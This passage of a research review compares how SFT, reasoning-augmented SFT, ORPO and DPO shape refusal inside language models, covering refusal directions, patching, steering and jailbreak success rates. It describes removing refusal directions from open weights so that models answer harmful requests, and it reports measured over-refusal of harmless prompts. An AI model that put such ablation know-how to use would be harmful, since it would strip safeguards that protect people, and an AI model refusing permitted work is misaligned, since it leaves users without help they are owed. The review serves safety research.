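ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error for Qwen. SFT had the highest over-refusal rate in all three models. The Llama model trained with SFT refused most of the harmless prompts, yet nearly half of the WildJailbreak attacks on it succeeded.

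Reasoning helped a great deal against StrongREJECT but much less against WildJailbreak, where it made no clear difference in Llama or Qwen. In one of the paper's examples of failed reasoning, Llama received a request for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. It reasoned that this was creative writing and therefore safe, and wrote the posts.

The difference between SFT and ORPO is much larger than we would expect from their losses. The additional safety examples could explain ORPO's resistance to attacks, but they do not obviously explain why it also refused fewer harmless prompts than SFT, since we would normally expect training on safety data alone to make a model more cautious.

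Another comparison modestly supports ORPO. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) took chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them further on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six objectives with the same tasks and settings. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics, the average attack success rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO. On the other three subjects, the differences between these methods were smaller than the margins of error. The data were not fully matched either, because the rejected answers for ORPO and DPO included unsafe ones that SFT never used. This experiment also measured how well existing refusals survived ordinary training, whereas Nguyen and colleagues taught refusal from the start.

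### The refusal directions

Nguyen and colleagues found a refusal direction at every layer of every model by taking the difference between average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done. They used 256 pairs of prompts and compared the directions by cosine similarity. They also measured each direction's strength by dividing its length by the average length of the hidden states at that layer, because hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer.

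All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In at least two of the models, the SFT and ORPO directions were most similar in the middle and late layers. In Gemma, all three directions came closer together in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions came closer together in the middle layers. The directions converged least in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's directions converged more because Google had trained it to imitate a larger model, but they did not test this.

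The strength of the direction followed a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen. Under SFT and ORPO, it peaked at about layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen, then declined. Under reasoning-augmented SFT, it rose gradually through the network and never peaked sharply. In Gemma, by contrast, the ORPO direction was strongest in the late layers.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning-augmented SFT distributes the refusal signal across layers, while the other methods concentrate it. The measurement shows little about how many directions carry the signal or which layers the model needs in order to refuse.

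The directions did not depend much on which of the 256 prompt pairs the researchers used. When they resampled the pairs, the new directions had cosines above 0.9 with the original ones, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where the cosines were 0.7 to 0.8. But they trained each model only once per method, so resampling cannot show how much the directions would change if they repeated the training. Repeated training runs can differ a lot. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that differed only in their random seed. Two of the resulting models scored about 76 on average and the third scored 68.7, a larger gap than any change to the data or training recipe produced in that study.

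SFT and ORPO were the closest pair in all three model families, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't just training noise. If noise alone decided which two of the three methods looked most alike, the chance of this result would be 1 in 27. The broad pattern is therefore more credible than any single cosine or the exact layer of a peak.

A more serious difficulty is that the models begin their answers differently. After SFT or ORPO, a model typically refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one immediately. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Gemma and Qwen start with a block of reasoning in both cases. The hidden state at the end of the prompt then has to produce the same next token for harmful and harmless prompts, and whether the model refuses can be determined later. A weaker or later refusal signal at the end of the prompt could simply reflect this delay.

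*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds of model had fairly similar refusal signals while processing a harmful prompt, but the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply at the first token of the answer. Most of their answers opened with words such as "Okay", even when the model later refused. The written reasoning can also contribute to the refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), changing the hidden states of a Llama-based reasoning model reversed 39% of refusals when the reasoning was kept fixed and 70% when it was removed.

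The Llama results partly test the first explanation. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Llama did not always write out its reasoning, and it refused immediately in the example Nguyen and colleagues give of a direct harmful request. Its refusal direction still differed from those produced by SFT and ORPO, and its signal still rose gradually. So the delay probably does not explain the whole difference, but a fair comparison would also measure the direction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer.

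### Attention heads and MLP blocks

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components that produce refusal. They first patched whole layers, copying the hidden state at one layer from a harmless run into a harmful one. They calculated the effect as

effect = (s(patched) − s(harmful)) / (s(harmless) − s(harmful))

where s is the score of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token. Suppose s is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. A patch that lowers it from 6 to 3 has an effect of 0.3, and one that raises it to 9 has an effect of −0.3. A positive effect means that the component was promoting refusal, and a negative effect means that it was suppressing it.

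For the five layers with the largest effects, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate the effect of every attention head. This method uses the gradient of s and doesn't require a separate run for each head, but its estimates can be inaccurate and even have the wrong sign. The researchers therefore measured the actual effects of the five highest-ranked heads and the five layers' MLP blocks by patching each one individually.

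In all nine models, patching had its largest effect in late layers. The method makes this likely, because a patch just before the output replaces most of what determines the next token. Because the effects peaked late, the search for heads and MLP blocks mainly covered the end of the network. Nguyen and colleagues argue that effects in early layers would reflect ideas about harm from pre-training rather than refusal itself. But in the audio model Foo and Lee studied, the effect of removing the refusal direction peaked well before the last layers, so important components may lie outside the layers Nguyen and colleagues searched.

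The next table gives the main results. "Stability" is the average rank correlation between the original ranking of the components and rankings from resampled prompt pairs. A value of 1 means the order never changed.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33); stability 0.75 | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90); stability 0.81 | Effect spread over several MLPs; stability 0.63 |
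| Gemma | All tested components between +0.24 and +0.47; stability 0.45 | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44); stability 0.93 | All tested components between +0.24 and +0.47; stability 0.39 |
| Qwen | Late MLPs promote refusal; stability 0.79 | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36); stability 0.90 | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48); stability 0.87 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe a shift in Llama from attention heads under SFT to MLP blocks under reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO. The prominent head under SFT has a negative effect, which means that it works against refusal and that disabling it should make the model refuse more. The shift therefore does not mean that SFT stored refusal in one head. The same head suppressed refusal less strongly under reasoning-augmented SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15).

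In the study, refusal was most concentrated in Llama after reasoning-augmented SFT. Patching a single MLP block in the last layer moved the score 90% of the way to its value on a harmless prompt. But the refusal signal in the same model rose gradually across the layers, so whether refusal looks localized or distributed can depend on the measure used.

In Gemma, the effects under SFT and ORPO were fairly even, and replacing any one of the tested components had an effect of at least 0.24. Refusal in these two models is distributed over late components, and each of them seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues call this arrangement redundant, but replacing one component would have changed little if the others could have sustained refusal alone.

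Qwen relied mainly on MLP blocks under all three methods. The strongest attention head in its ORPO version, head 11 in layer 31, had an effect of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for the MLP in layer 32. Earlier work traced safety in Llama models to a small set of attention heads. This result suggests that such findings do not carry over to every model family.

The component results are therefore weaker evidence than the directions that reasoning creates a distinct kind of refusal in all three model families. The top component under reasoning-augmented SFT was always an MLP block, but it promoted refusal in Llama and suppressed it in Gemma and Qwen. MLP blocks also dominated under ORPO in Llama and under every method in Qwen. Differences in how the answers begin may again affect the comparison, since Gemma and Qwen start with reasoning whether or not they go on to refuse.

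When many components have similar effects, small changes in the prompts will reorder them. The low stability in Gemma under SFT and ORPO therefore does not weaken the finding that these effects are similar, but it is a reason not to single out any one component as the main site of refusal in these two versions.

Resampling from one set of prompts also cannot show whether the ranking would hold for other kinds of harmful requests. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on variants of the same tasks, such as completing sentences or doing arithmetic. Researchers identified the components behind each variant separately and tested them on the other variants. The two sets of components each explained the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants.

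Even the sorting of prompts varied when Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice with the same settings. Between the runs, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. These changes can alter the effects, because the formula divides by the difference between the harmful and harmless scores. They also make small differences in over-refusal, such as the 4.4 points between SFT and ORPO in Gemma, less reliable.

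Nguyen and colleagues argue that the components help explain which attacks succeed. After SFT, role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time against Llama, and attacks that reframe the request succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time against Gemma. They attribute these successes to attention heads, which they consider sensitive to wording. But when they patched Gemma, the effects were not concentrated in attention heads. The effects were also spread about equally evenly across components in Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions, although no StrongREJECT attack succeeded against the ORPO version.

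The paper links Qwen's reliance on MLP blocks to a weakness against encoded requests, such as those with vowels removed. The untrained Qwen model already had this weakness, with attack success above 70%. After ORPO, 18.3% of the requests without vowels still succeeded. Qwen may instead be good at reading such text, and the refusal training may not have covered it fully. With only 60 prompts per attack type, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

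### Steering the models

Nguyen and colleagues next added a multiple of the refusal direction to the hidden states while the models answered. The multiplier α sets how strongly this pushes the model towards refusal, or away from it if α is negative. They compared five "recognition layers", where the refusal direction was strongest, with five "execution layers", where patching had the largest effect. The names reflect a theory that models first recognise harm and later act on it.

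The experiment used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether steering damaged the models. The table shows the results as α rose from 0 to 20. Attack success is the share of 250 WildJailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Model and training | Steered layers | Attack success (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
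| | execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented SFT | recognition | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| | execution | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, SFT | recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| | execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | recognition | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
| | execution | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering works better at recognition layers than at execution layers. The results clearly supported this in Gemma after reasoning-augmented SFT and in Qwen after SFT. In Qwen after ORPO, however, steering at execution layers reduced attacks slightly more and left MMLU accuracy intact. In Qwen after reasoning-augmented SFT, the two sets of layers largely coincided, and steering had almost no effect on attacks. The comparison is also uneven because hidden states usually grow through the network, so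 the same α may be a smaller relative change at execution layers, which tend to come later.

The starting values show how noisy the results are. At α = 0 the researchers added nothing, so the choice of layers should not matter. Yet Qwen's MMLU accuracy after ORPO was 49.5% with the intervention set up at one group of layers and 57.0% at the other. Because each result comes from a single run, a difference of a few points means little.

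Steering Llama at α = 10 reduced its MMLU accuracy to zero after SFT and ORPO, and to 4% after reasoning-augmented SFT. Nguyen and colleagues infer that refusal and knowledge overlap inside Llama, but a vector that was too large for Llama could have caused the same drop. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. Before steering, the SFT version had scored 35.5% and the ORPO version 28.5%, so there was little measurable knowledge to lose.

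The researchers also steered single attention heads, with poor results. In Llama after SFT, they steered the head that suppressed refusal. At a steering strength of α = 20, the model repeated the word "I", and even at α = 0 it only repeated the question. Steering at zero strength should not change the answer, so the failure probably came from how they implemented the intervention.

In Gemma after SFT, steering one head barely changed attack success. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the change. A simpler explanation is that the head was one of many with similar effects, and changing it alone may not have been enough. To show compensation, they would have had to measure how the other components responded.

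Most of these experiments pushed models towards refusal, so they do not test whether anyone could remove it. In two cases, Nguyen and colleagues pushed models away from refusal to reduce over-refusal. In Gemma after ORPO, steering whole layers cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen after SFT, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

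Gemma thus kept refusing harmful requests after a push that removed about a third of its mistaken refusals. This is encouraging for correcting over-refusal, but a moderate push is a weaker test than removing the direction completely. The two cases differ in both model and training method, so they cannot show which method makes refusal harder to remove. The researchers also did not retrain the finished models to see how quickly they would lose their refusals.

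### The proposed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a well-trained model should have three properties. Distributed encoding means that refusal is not concentrated in a few components. Separability means that steering towards safety leaves the model's other abilities intact. Granular correctability means that developers can correct refusal through small edits, for example to a single component. They conclude that none of the three training methods provides all three properties, which they call an "alignment trilemma".

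Their reasons do not always match their definitions. They count the overhead of writing out the reasoning against reasoning-augmented SFT, although overhead is not one of the three properties. They also say ORPO fails on separability because it over-refuses. But separability concerns what steering does to a model's abilities, and Gemma's MMLU accuracy stayed between 44% and 47% when they steered its ORPO version. SFT also over-refused more than ORPO in all three model families, so over-refusal would count more heavily against SFT.

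Under the definitions as written, Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions both have distributed encoding and separability. They lack correctability through edits to single components. This follows almost directly from the distributed encoding, because if many components contribute about equally to refusal, changing one will rarely correct it.

But refusal can be distributed over components and still be concentrated in particular directions of the hidden states. Steering the ORPO-trained version of Gemma along one direction reduced its over-refusal, although steering a single head did not. A small change to the hidden states could therefore correct a model even if its encoding is distributed.

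Public weights create a more basic conflict between correctability and durability. If developers can make a small edit that reduces refusals, anyone who downloads the model can use a similar edit to remove them. So easy correction is an advantage only if the developers control who can edit the model.

None of the three methods provided all the properties at once in the nine models tested, but other methods might. Preference training on answers that include reasoning is an obvious candidate. Nguyen and colleagues left it out because they would have needed reasoning that leads to unsafe answers, which well-aligned models often refuse to write. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling several answers from a model already trained with reasoning-augmented SFT and ranking them by harmfulness. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting pairs with a version of DPO that weights the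 reasoning and the final answer separately. Average attack success fell from 5.4% to 0.8%. Repeating the measurements of directions and components on such a model would show whether preference training changes how refusal is stored when answers already include reasoning.

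## Refusal directions in models trained in different ways

ORPO was the only preference method tested in the nine-model experiment. Other studies cover a wider range of training, including DPO and the combinations of methods that companies use for their chat models. Most of these studies examined models that were already trained, so they had less control over how the training differed.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

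In 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They list the six Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the seven Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 models as aligned by preference optimization. In every model, removing a single direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

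A single controlling direction can therefore form with or without preference training. Smaller differences between the training methods would be hard to detect in this sample, because the model families also differ in design, size and data.

One result does look like a difference between methods. The researchers made the removal permanent by editing the weights, then gave the edited models 159 harmful requests. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

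| Edited model | Aligned by | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | preference optimization | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | preference optimization | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | preference optimization | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | fine-tuning | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | fine-tuning | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | fine-tuning | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama-2 models seem far more robust than the Qwen models with the system prompt, but most of the gap disappears without it. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, although the researchers' further analysis suggested that this difference did not explain the whole gap. Even after the edit, the Llama-2 models could still decline harmful requests when their instructions told them to.

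The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later studies have found more than one direction and begun to distinguish how models represent harm from how they represent refusal.

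### From one direction to several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging hidden states, and kept the model's weights frozen. Their loss favours a direction if removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones or better, and removing them lowered TruthfulQA scores by roughly 40% less.

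They then trained several perpendicular directions together, requiring each direction and every mixture of them with non-negative weights to control refusal. For example, if b₁ and b₂ are two of these directions, 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ must also control refusal. These mixtures form a cone, and the researchers found cones with up to five dimensions.

Removing any single direction in the cone is enough to make the model comply, so the extra directions give an attacker more targets without providing a backup.

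Perpendicular directions can also belong to the same mechanism. Removing b₁ at one layer may change how much of b₂ the later layers produce. Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction not change the model's use of the other anywhere in the network. Some pairs of directions passed, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. But the search finds directions that can control refusal, and training may not have put the model's own refusal signal in all of them.

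Other studies distinguish recognising harm from refusing. In the main experiment, as described in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it. The two directions had separable effects. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found the same structure in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverged most in the late layers.

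A training method could therefore change how well a model recognises harm, how readily it refuses, or how strongly recognising harm leads it to refuse. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts that the model mostly refuses with harmless ones that it mostly answers. Both harm recognition and refusal differ between the two sets, so the resulting direction can't be used to separate these effects.

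The refusal direction also depends on the type of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used eleven sets of prompts to measure directions in three chat models. Some prompts were harmful, while others asked for something the model cannot do, left out necessary information, or only sounded harmful. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing information or abilities.

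Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At higher strengths, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The detailed figures come from settings so strong that Gemma refused at least 93% of the harmless prompts, which would make differences between directions hard to see. The researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Some cited the law, and others stressed that the model was not human.

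Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that the models no longer refused. The mixed direction comes from prompts drawn from all eleven sets.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Missing information | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
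| Mixed | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each type of refusal has the direction c + s, where c is common to all types, s is specific to one type, and all these parts have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between any two types is then 0.5, in line with the measurements. If a researcher removes the direction c + s₁ from a hidden state equal to c + s₂, the result is ½c + s₂ − ½s₁, so half of the common part remains. The average of all eleven directions is c plus one eleventh of each specific part. Removing this average direction from the same hidden state removes c completely.

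The figures do not fully match the rest of the paper, which reports that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of the other kinds. That should have produced an overall effect larger than 2% to 14%. The strong effect of the mixed direction still implies that single-purpose prompt sets can miss much of what drives refusal. Ablation may appear to have little effect on a model because the researchers' prompts did not match the refusals it had learned.

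The paper also examined the directions with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few recognisable features. The eleven types of refusal shared a small core of features and had others for particular subjects or styles. This supports the view that the directions have a common part and specific parts, at least in Gemma and Llama, the two models that had suitable autoencoders.

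### Truthfulness and refusal before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) followed two kinds of direction through the stages of training. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models built on it: an SFT model from the Tülu 3 project and Meta's Instruct model, which had been through every stage of Meta's post-training.

Each model's truthfulness direction was the difference between its average hidden states for true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. The directions were very similar in the base model and the two trained models. Probes based on the base model's direction classified statements as true or false in the trained models about as accurately as probes made for those models. Across six datasets, their accuracy ranged from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better.

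Adding or subtracting the base model's direction could also switch a model's verdict on a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the base model's direction scored 0.92 in the SFT model and 0.90 in the Instruct model for statements about cities. The models' own directions scored 0.91 and 0.88.

Refusal directions did not transfer in this way. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. The next table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused after the researchers removed a direction from it.

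| Direction removed | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Base model's | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SFT model's | not reported | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Instruct model's | not reported | not reported | 0.01 |

Removing each model's own refusal direction almost eliminated refusal in the Instruct model, but the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful prompts. Taken alone, these figures suggest that SFT spread refusal more widely, or that later training concentrated it.

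When the researchers added the SFT model's refusal direction to its hidden states, the model refused every harmless prompt, so the direction was sufficient for refusal even though the model could mostly refuse without it. The same direction was much more important in the Instruct model, where removing it cut refusals from 0.98 to 0.36. It is therefore unlikely to be mere noise. The SFT model may have had a second route to refusal, which would be true redundancy. It may also have learned several types of refusal from its varied training data, in which case a direction based on one set of harmful prompts would miss part of the signal.

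The experiment cannot show that the training method caused the difference, because the SFT model and the Instruct model come from different developers, who used different data and different amounts of training. Meta's recipe also included SFT, so the experiment compares one developer's first stage with another's complete recipe. Arditi and colleagues' results count against a general rule, since ablation worked on Qwen and Yi models that they list as aligned by fine-tuning. A cleaner test would take one developer's SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it, and remove a direction from each.

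The truthfulness and refusal results are also hard to compare. All three models can judge whether a statement is true, so the truthfulness direction reflects the same ability in each. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its "refusal direction" is largely the difference between harmful and harmless topics, while the directions in the trained models also reflect the decision to refuse. A harmfulness direction, measured on the tokens of the user's instruction, would compare more fairly with the truthfulness direction. If it stayed stable from the base model onward, post-training would have preserved how the model recognizes harm and changed how it responds.

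Adding the base model's direction did have one effect that fits this reading. It made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but made the Instruct model refuse only 8%. The SFT model apparently turned the older signal into refusals far more than the Instruct model did. It is again unclear whether this difference comes from the training method or the data.

### One Llama model trained with SFT and with DPO

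Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused plain harmful requests, to resist jailbreaks, one with SFT and the other with DPO. Both runs used 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts, the same learning rate and one pass through the data.

Instead of comparing harmful with harmless prompts, they compared each trained model with the original. For every layer, they recorded the hidden state at the first token of the answer, before and after training, and fitted the equation

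h(after) ≈ W·h(before) + b

Here W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b would be zero. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the original hidden state.

Each direction's share of the change is its squared singular value in W − I divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose combined share reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if the singular values are 9.5, 2.4 and 2, their squares are about 90, 6 and 4, so the shares are about 90%, 6% and 4%. The effective rank depends on the threshold, and here it is 1 at 90%, 2 at 95% and 3 at 99%. The second direction adds only about 6%, even though its singular value is about a quarter of the largest, because the values are squared.

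After both kinds of training, a few directions accounted for most of the change. With SFT, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer, while with DPO it kept rising through the last layer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if DPO made an unusually simple change.

The difference most likely comes from the answers each model was trained to give. Pan and colleagues say in the main text that SFT taught the model to refuse, but in the appendix they describe training it to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. The DPO version learned to prefer full refusals to harmful answers, and full answers to needless refusals. A model that must begin with one of two labels needs little more than a single direction at the last layer, where hidden states turn into token scores, while a model that writes full answers may begin in many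 ways. The researchers also attribute the contrast to DPO's more varied outputs. To isolate the effect of the loss, they would have had to run SFT on DPO's preferred answers.

The different targets also make it harder to compare how quickly SFT and DPO teach resistance to attacks. DPO was slower. After training that included 40 examples of PAIR, an attack that often places a request in an imaginary scenario, the average harmfulness score on new PAIR prompts was 0.000 for SFT and 0.167 for DPO, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a bare safety label can hardly contain harmful advice, so a low score was easier to achieve with SFT.

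The study found that the largest component of the change at layer 25 controlled refusal in the SFT model, and removing it eliminated the model's ability to refuse. Smaller components had narrower roles. One at layer 14 responded to phrases such as "Sure, I'm happy to help" in combination with "Imagine". Removing it stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts but left its resistance to other attacks intact. Another responded to words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical" and counteracted refusal. The study reports these removals only for the SFT model, so the results do not show whether DPO produces similar components.

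#### Why DPO can look rank-one in one study and not in another

Raina and colleagues found that DPO moved the last hidden states of Llama-2-7B along almost a single line. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' result because the two groups measured different things. Raina and colleagues calculated the rank from the full shifts, so a vector shared by every prompt makes the change look rank-one. Pan and colleagues fitted the constant vector b separately and calculated the rank from W − I, which excludes that shared shift.

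Suppose DPO adds (5, 0) to every hidden state, plus a small amount that varies from prompt to prompt. The first method finds a change almost entirely along (5, 0). The second assigns (5, 0) to b and measures only the small varying part, which might have many directions. If nothing varied, W − I would be zero and have no directions to count. The same model could therefore produce both results.

The varying part could matter more for selective refusal, but it is harder to estimate. Pan and colleagues fitted W on hidden states from the roughly 2,600 training prompts, and each hidden state in this model contains 4,096 numbers. Many different matrices can fit so few examples equally well, and their ranks may differ.

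The experiments also differed in their starting points and training. Raina and colleagues trained on general preference data and froze the output vectors, whereas the Llama-3.1 model had already been through Meta's post-training and was then trained to resist a specific set of jailbreaks. Applying both measurements to the same pair of SFT and DPO models would resolve most of the disagreement.

### Which layers carry preferences

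Directions describe how a model changed but not which layers produced the change. To find those layers, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) patched between the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it copied the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured the change in log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), the base model's preference for the better answer. The effects were largest around layer 8, the middle of the 16-layer network, and small in early and late layers.

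He supported this with a LASSO regression, which sets the weights of less useful predictors to zero. The regression predicted the patching effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer, and only layer 8 kept a non-zero weight. But when several predictors are closely related, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest, and distances at neighbouring layers are usually closely related. The weight was also negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller effect.

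The weak effect of patching the late layers is puzzling. If the patch covered all tokens, copying the Instruct model's hidden states after the last layer should make the base model score the answers almost exactly as the Instruct model does. A small effect there would mean that the two models' preferences hardly differed. A much larger effect at layer 8 would then have to come from something other than simply transferring what post-training added, such as a mismatch between the Instruct model's hidden states and the base model's later layers.

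Chaudhury also reports that four components of the hidden states at layer 9 reproduced nearly the whole effect. He gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text but 98.6% in a table. If the higher figure is right, the result is unsurprising because the components kept almost all the variation in the hidden states. They also came from the Instruct model's hidden states as a whole, so they may not represent what training changed.

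The experiment also does not isolate a training method. Chaudhury labels the Instruct model "DPO" in a figure but describes it elsewhere as the product of supervised fine-tuning. His result does not contradict the late-layer effects in the nine-model experiment, because the two experiments tested different things. The nine-model experiment exchanged hidden states between harmful and harmless prompts within one model to find which layers affect the choice between refusing and complying. Chaudhury patched between a base model and a trained one to find which layers' trained states can improve the base model's preferences.

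Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, isolated the effect of adding DPO, although not for refusal. Their main test used questions supplied with text that contradicts what the model learned in pre-training. The preferred answer follows the text. In Llama-3-8B, they set the output of one attention layer at a time to zero and measured the change in the margin between the preferred answer's score and the alternative's. A layer supports the preference if disabling it lowers the margin, and opposes it if the margin rises.

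Before DPO, layers often had opposite effects on the margin in favor of the preferred answer. For 283 of 300 questions, at least one attention layer raised the margin by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO changed a layer's average effect by 1.00 and reversed the sign in 8 of the 32 layers. Afterwards, 11 layers still lowered the margin on average.

These changes reach many layers, which fits poorly with the idea that DPO only adds a shift near the output. They could still come from a simple shift at an early layer that later layers turn into varied effects. The amount of opposition also depended on the task. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, only 28 of 300 inputs had layers pulling in both directions, even with a threshold of 0.01, though this threshold is on a different scale. Zhang and colleagues did not give the same model an equal amount of extra SFT,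 so the reorganisation may come from further training in general.

If refusal works in a similar way, a model could refuse reliably even though some of its layers push towards compliance. Training or editing could then make the model comply just by weakening the layers that support refusal.

### Choosing a baseline for a probe

Several of these studies use a direction as a probe and treat high accuracy as a sign that the direction captures what the model has learned. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that this inference depends heavily on what the accuracy is compared with. Agarwal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then tried to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt which of the five a recipe would leave out.

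The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, 6.4 points better than a predictor that ignores the hidden state and uses only how often the model omits each ingredient. That predictor is right 77.4% of the time because omission rates vary widely. The model omitted heavy cream from 94% of recipes and garlic from only 19%. Always guessing the more common outcome across all ingredients would be right 65.0% of the time, 18.8 points below the best probe. At layer 8, the probes did no better than the predictor that uses each ingredient's rate, and at the last layer, the linear probe did 9 points worse than it.

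Even the remaining gain may not be due to the training. It came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most from dish to dish. A recipe can lack soy sauce because the model learned to avoid it or because the dish never contains it, so the probe may have detected only the cuisine.

Agarwal also found a difference between training methods that the probe was not designed to detect. He trained some versions with SFT on edited recipes and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Both methods raised compliance from 4% to about 90%. He then asked the models what a professional chef would use in a traditional version of each dish. The original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, the SFT models for 36% and the GRPO models for 14%. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the ingredients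 were absent, while the SFT examples were complete recipes, which may have preserved more of the models' related knowledge. Two models can therefore follow a rule equally often even if one has learned to avoid the words in a much wider range of contexts.

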